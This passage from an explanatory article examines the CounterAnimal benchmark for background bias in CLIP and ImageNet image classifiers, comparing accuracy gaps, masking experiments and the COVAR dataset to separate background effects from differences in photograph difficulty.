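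The easy background is therefore not defined as the more common one. To check whether it is more common, the researchers counted the backgrounds in the 100 LAION-5B images that best matched each animal's name. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Arctic foxes are an exception, with 23 pictures on snow, the easy background, and 26 on grass. Some of the counts are tiny. Flamingos had one picture on water and none against the sky.

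Choosing the two extremes also exaggerates the difference. The groups average about 146 photographs. Suppose there are four groups of this size and a classifier has a 60% chance of recognising the animal in a photograph, whatever the background. Its accuracy on the best and worst groups will then differ by about 8 points on average by chance alone, which is enough to pass the 5-point rule. Part of such a difference can carry over to other classifiers, because a group may happen to contain more photographs that are hard for any classifier.

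### The accuracy gap

If $a_k^{\text{easy}}$ and $a_k^{\text{hard}}$ are a classifier's accuracies on the two groups for animal $k$, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{k=1}^{45}\big(a_k^{\text{easy}} - a_k^{\text{hard}}\big)$$

The model used for selection recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, so polar bears contribute 26.7 points to the sum. Each animal counts equally, however many photographs it has. If each photograph counts equally instead, the gap for ConvNeXt-L, an ImageNet network, rises from 7.7 to 12.3 points.

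The table shows the gap for several networks. The last column comes from CounterAnimal-I, a second version for which the researchers selected the backgrounds using an ImageNet ResNet-50. DataComp is a collection of web images filtered more strictly than LAION.

| Network (2024 results) | Easy | Hard | Gap | Gap on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the backgrounds for CounterAnimal) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
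| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (chose the backgrounds for CounterAnimal-I) | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Every CLIP model in the main comparison did worse on the hard group. The gap was smaller for larger networks and for networks trained on filtered data. With ViT-B/16, switching the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which is five times larger, barely changed the gap (20.9 to 20.0), while training on DataComp lowered it to 16.1.

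On CounterAnimal, ImageNet networks generally had smaller gaps than CLIP models. On the project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, the researchers call ImageNet networks more robust than CLIP without limiting the claim to the cues in CounterAnimal. The last column contradicts this broader claim, because when an ImageNet network chose the backgrounds, the ImageNet ViT-B/16's gap almost doubled while the CLIP ViT-B/16's gap stayed about the same. The paper acknowledges this reversal and attributes it to differences between the two kinds of training data.

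The researchers also asked whether CLIP's training method protects it from spurious cues. They proved a theorem for a simplified CLIP model in which each image has only two features, the object and the background. If the two almost always agree in training, and the background is the stronger and less noisy signal, the model will misclassify about half or more of the images in which they disagree. The theorem doesn't show that real photographs meet these conditions.

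The CounterAnimal paper also reports an experiment in which a CLIP ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned on COCO objects with coloured backgrounds, where 80% of each class had the same colour. When the colours changed, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 21.0%. After ordinary supervised training, it fell from 94.8% to 1.3%. The background clearly caused these drops because only its colour had changed, whereas two groups of wildlife photographs can differ in many other ways.

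### Removing the background

The selecting model recognised 87.8% of the vultures in the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. It may rely on the sky as a cue, or it may recognise vultures better when their wings are spread, as they usually are in the sky, than when they are folded, as they usually are in trees.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used masks to separate the two explanations. A segmentation program called HQES outlined everything in the photograph. For each outline $m$, they made a picture $c(x,m)$ by turning everything outside the outline grey, cropping to a square around the object and enlarging the result. They then kept the outline that gave the correct animal $y$ the highest probability:

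$$m^* = \underset{m}{\arg\max}\; p_y\big(c(x,m)\big)$$

If the background caused the entire gap, the gap should disappear in these pictures. It shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points for CLIP ViT-L/14 with OpenAI's data. It barely changed for two models trained on filtered data, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a larger model. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the easy photographs may be 8 to 10 points easier for reasons other than the background.

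They also cite AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole photograph and uses the mask only as a guide to where to focus.

Because the program uses the correct answer to choose the outline, it could pick a patch of water that leads the model to predict "flamingo". In a sample of 100 pictures from a different dataset, the method picked something other than the bird in only five. Choosing the outline that gave the most confident predictions across five CLIP models, without using the correct answer, produced almost the same gap on CounterAnimal (8.8 points).

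With $a'$ for the accuracies after masking, the part of the gap that masking removes from the OpenAI model is

$$(a_{\text{easy}} - a_{\text{hard}}) - (a'_{\text{easy}} - a'_{\text{hard}}) = 15.0 - 8.5 = 6.5$$

The background may account for more or less than these 6.5 points. Cropping makes all the animals about the same size, so some of the improvement may come from enlarging small animals. On the other hand, imperfect masks can leave some of the background in the picture. With masks from a less accurate program, the remaining gap was 12.7 points, and better masks than those from HQES might bring it below 8.5. But leftover background can't easily explain a gap that barely changes when most of the background is removed.

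So for the two models trained on filtered data, CounterAnimal seems to measure mainly how much harder one group of photographs is than the other. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that filtering helps. If the difference in difficulty accounts for 6 to 10 points of every model's gap, the models with the smallest gaps may hardly use the background. The same could be true of ConvNeXt-L, whose gap is 7.7 points, but Rubinstein and colleagues tested only CLIP models on masked photographs.

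### Similar species, viewpoint and scale

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find out what causes the errors on CounterAnimal. Their method groups the patches of a photograph by similarity, blocks the model's access to one group at a time, and records how far the match with a class name falls. If $s$ is the original match and $s_k$ the match without group $k$, the group's weight in the heatmap is

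$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

For each wrong answer, they computed the heatmap for the predicted class and compared it with masks of the animal and the background. If the heatmap overlapped more with the background than with the animal, they counted the error as background-driven. For the other errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct animals look alike.

CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused about the same share of these errors in both groups, 6.2% and 7.3%. Across the whole dataset, 60.4% of the errors were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar mistaken for a cheetah.

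These shares imply that background-driven errors occurred in 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. Such errors would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups, a much smaller part than masking removed in Rubinstein and colleagues' test of the OpenAI model. The two studies used different CLIP models, but their results probably also differ because a heatmap can't show the effect of a missing cue. For example, a model might recognise flamingos partly by the water around them, and so label a flamingo in flight "crane" when no water is visible. The missing water caused the error, but the heatmap for "crane" can only highlight what is in the photograph. It highlights the bird, so the method counts the error as driven by the animal.

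Confusion between similar species doesn't rule out the background as a cause, because a background helps most when two animals are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. For CLIP ViT-L/14 with OpenAI's data, the accuracy gap between the easy and hard photographs shrinks from 15.1 to 2.9 points if the correct name only has to be among the model's five best matches. On the hard photographs, the model usually still ranks the right animal near the top. The right animal may lose first place because the helpful background is missing or because the animal is harder to see.

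Agarwal and colleagues built the COVAR dataset to separate these influences by changing one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They then made 11 more versions of each of these 33,000 pictures, changing the scale, viewpoint, position, orientation or cropping, for a total of 396,000 pictures.

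The new backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy barely fell for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for three. The table shows results for one of the 18 models tested, a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors as a share of all pictures |
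|---|---|---|---|
| New setting only | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| New setting, mirrored | 61.3% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| New setting, upside down | 48.3% | 15.2% | 7.9% |
| New setting and viewpoint | 30.3% | 17.1% | 11.9% |
| New setting and scale | 32.6% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that changes in scale make models rely more on the background, while changes in viewpoint cause errors mostly for other reasons. The result for scale agrees with Fatima and colleagues' finding that a random background does more harm when the object is small. The result for viewpoint is less clear. The background causes about the same share of errors as before, but errors become so much more common that the share of all pictures misclassified because of the background doubles.

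COVAR controls the differences between pictures better than CounterAnimal does, but its pictures are less real. An editing model that turns a swan around must invent a side that the photograph doesn't show, and some of the 23.8 points may come from damage to the object during editing. Researchers could check this by using the same model to place objects in their usual settings. COVAR also shows that viewpoint and scale can cause large losses, but it doesn't measure how much they differ between the easy and hard groups of CounterAnimal, where the researchers had already discarded photographs with the animal too small in the frame.

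Wang and colleagues published before these critiques, but two of their checks are relevant to them. They present the counts from LAION-5B and the different backgrounds in CounterAnimal-I as signs that the gaps reflect what each model learned from its training data. The backgrounds are mixed evidence, because among the nine animals for which the paper lists the backgrounds selected with each model, the hard background differed for seven but the easy one was the same for eight. The easy backgrounds may match because both models learned from similar photographs, or because the photographs on those backgrounds are clearer.

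Researchers still use CounterAnimal to test for background bias. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its datasets for removing unwanted concepts from image models.

### The same problem in cue-only photographs

The difficulty affects any comparison between natural photographs with and without a cue. People photograph an animal differently in different places, so changing the place also changes the distance, the light, the posture and what hides the animal. Using more photographs reduces chance differences between the groups but not these systematic ones. Ranking photographs by how strongly a cue appears, as Hosseini and colleagues do, doesn't remove them either. In CounterAnimal, they went unnoticed until researchers removed the background with masks and found that much of the gap remained.

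Cue-only photographs avoid part of this problem. If a classifier answers "hummingbird" for a photograph of an empty feeder, the error can't be due to an unusual view of the bird or confusion with a similar species. The false-positive rate therefore doesn't depend on how hard the birds are to recognise in other photographs, but the spurious AUC does, because it also uses photographs of the object.

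A false positive still doesn't show which part of the photograph caused it. Feeder photographs often contain flowers, and many are probably close-ups with a blurred garden behind, like photographs of hummingbirds. MaungMaung and colleagues' generated flowers misled all their classifiers only when the new background was blurred, so the style of the picture may matter as well as the flower. Dreyer and colleagues found that writing in the picture or a second meaning of the class name can also mislead CLIP. Someone who blames the feeder may therefore correct the wrong thing.

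A tester can also use masks here, by taking the feeder photographs that a classifier labels "hummingbird" and making two copies of each, one with the feeder covered and one with an equally large piece of the garden covered. If the label changes much more often when the feeder is covered, the feeder is probably the trigger. The side effects of covering part of a photograph should be similar in both sets, since both contain a patch. The tester needs to outline feeders only in the misclassified photographs.
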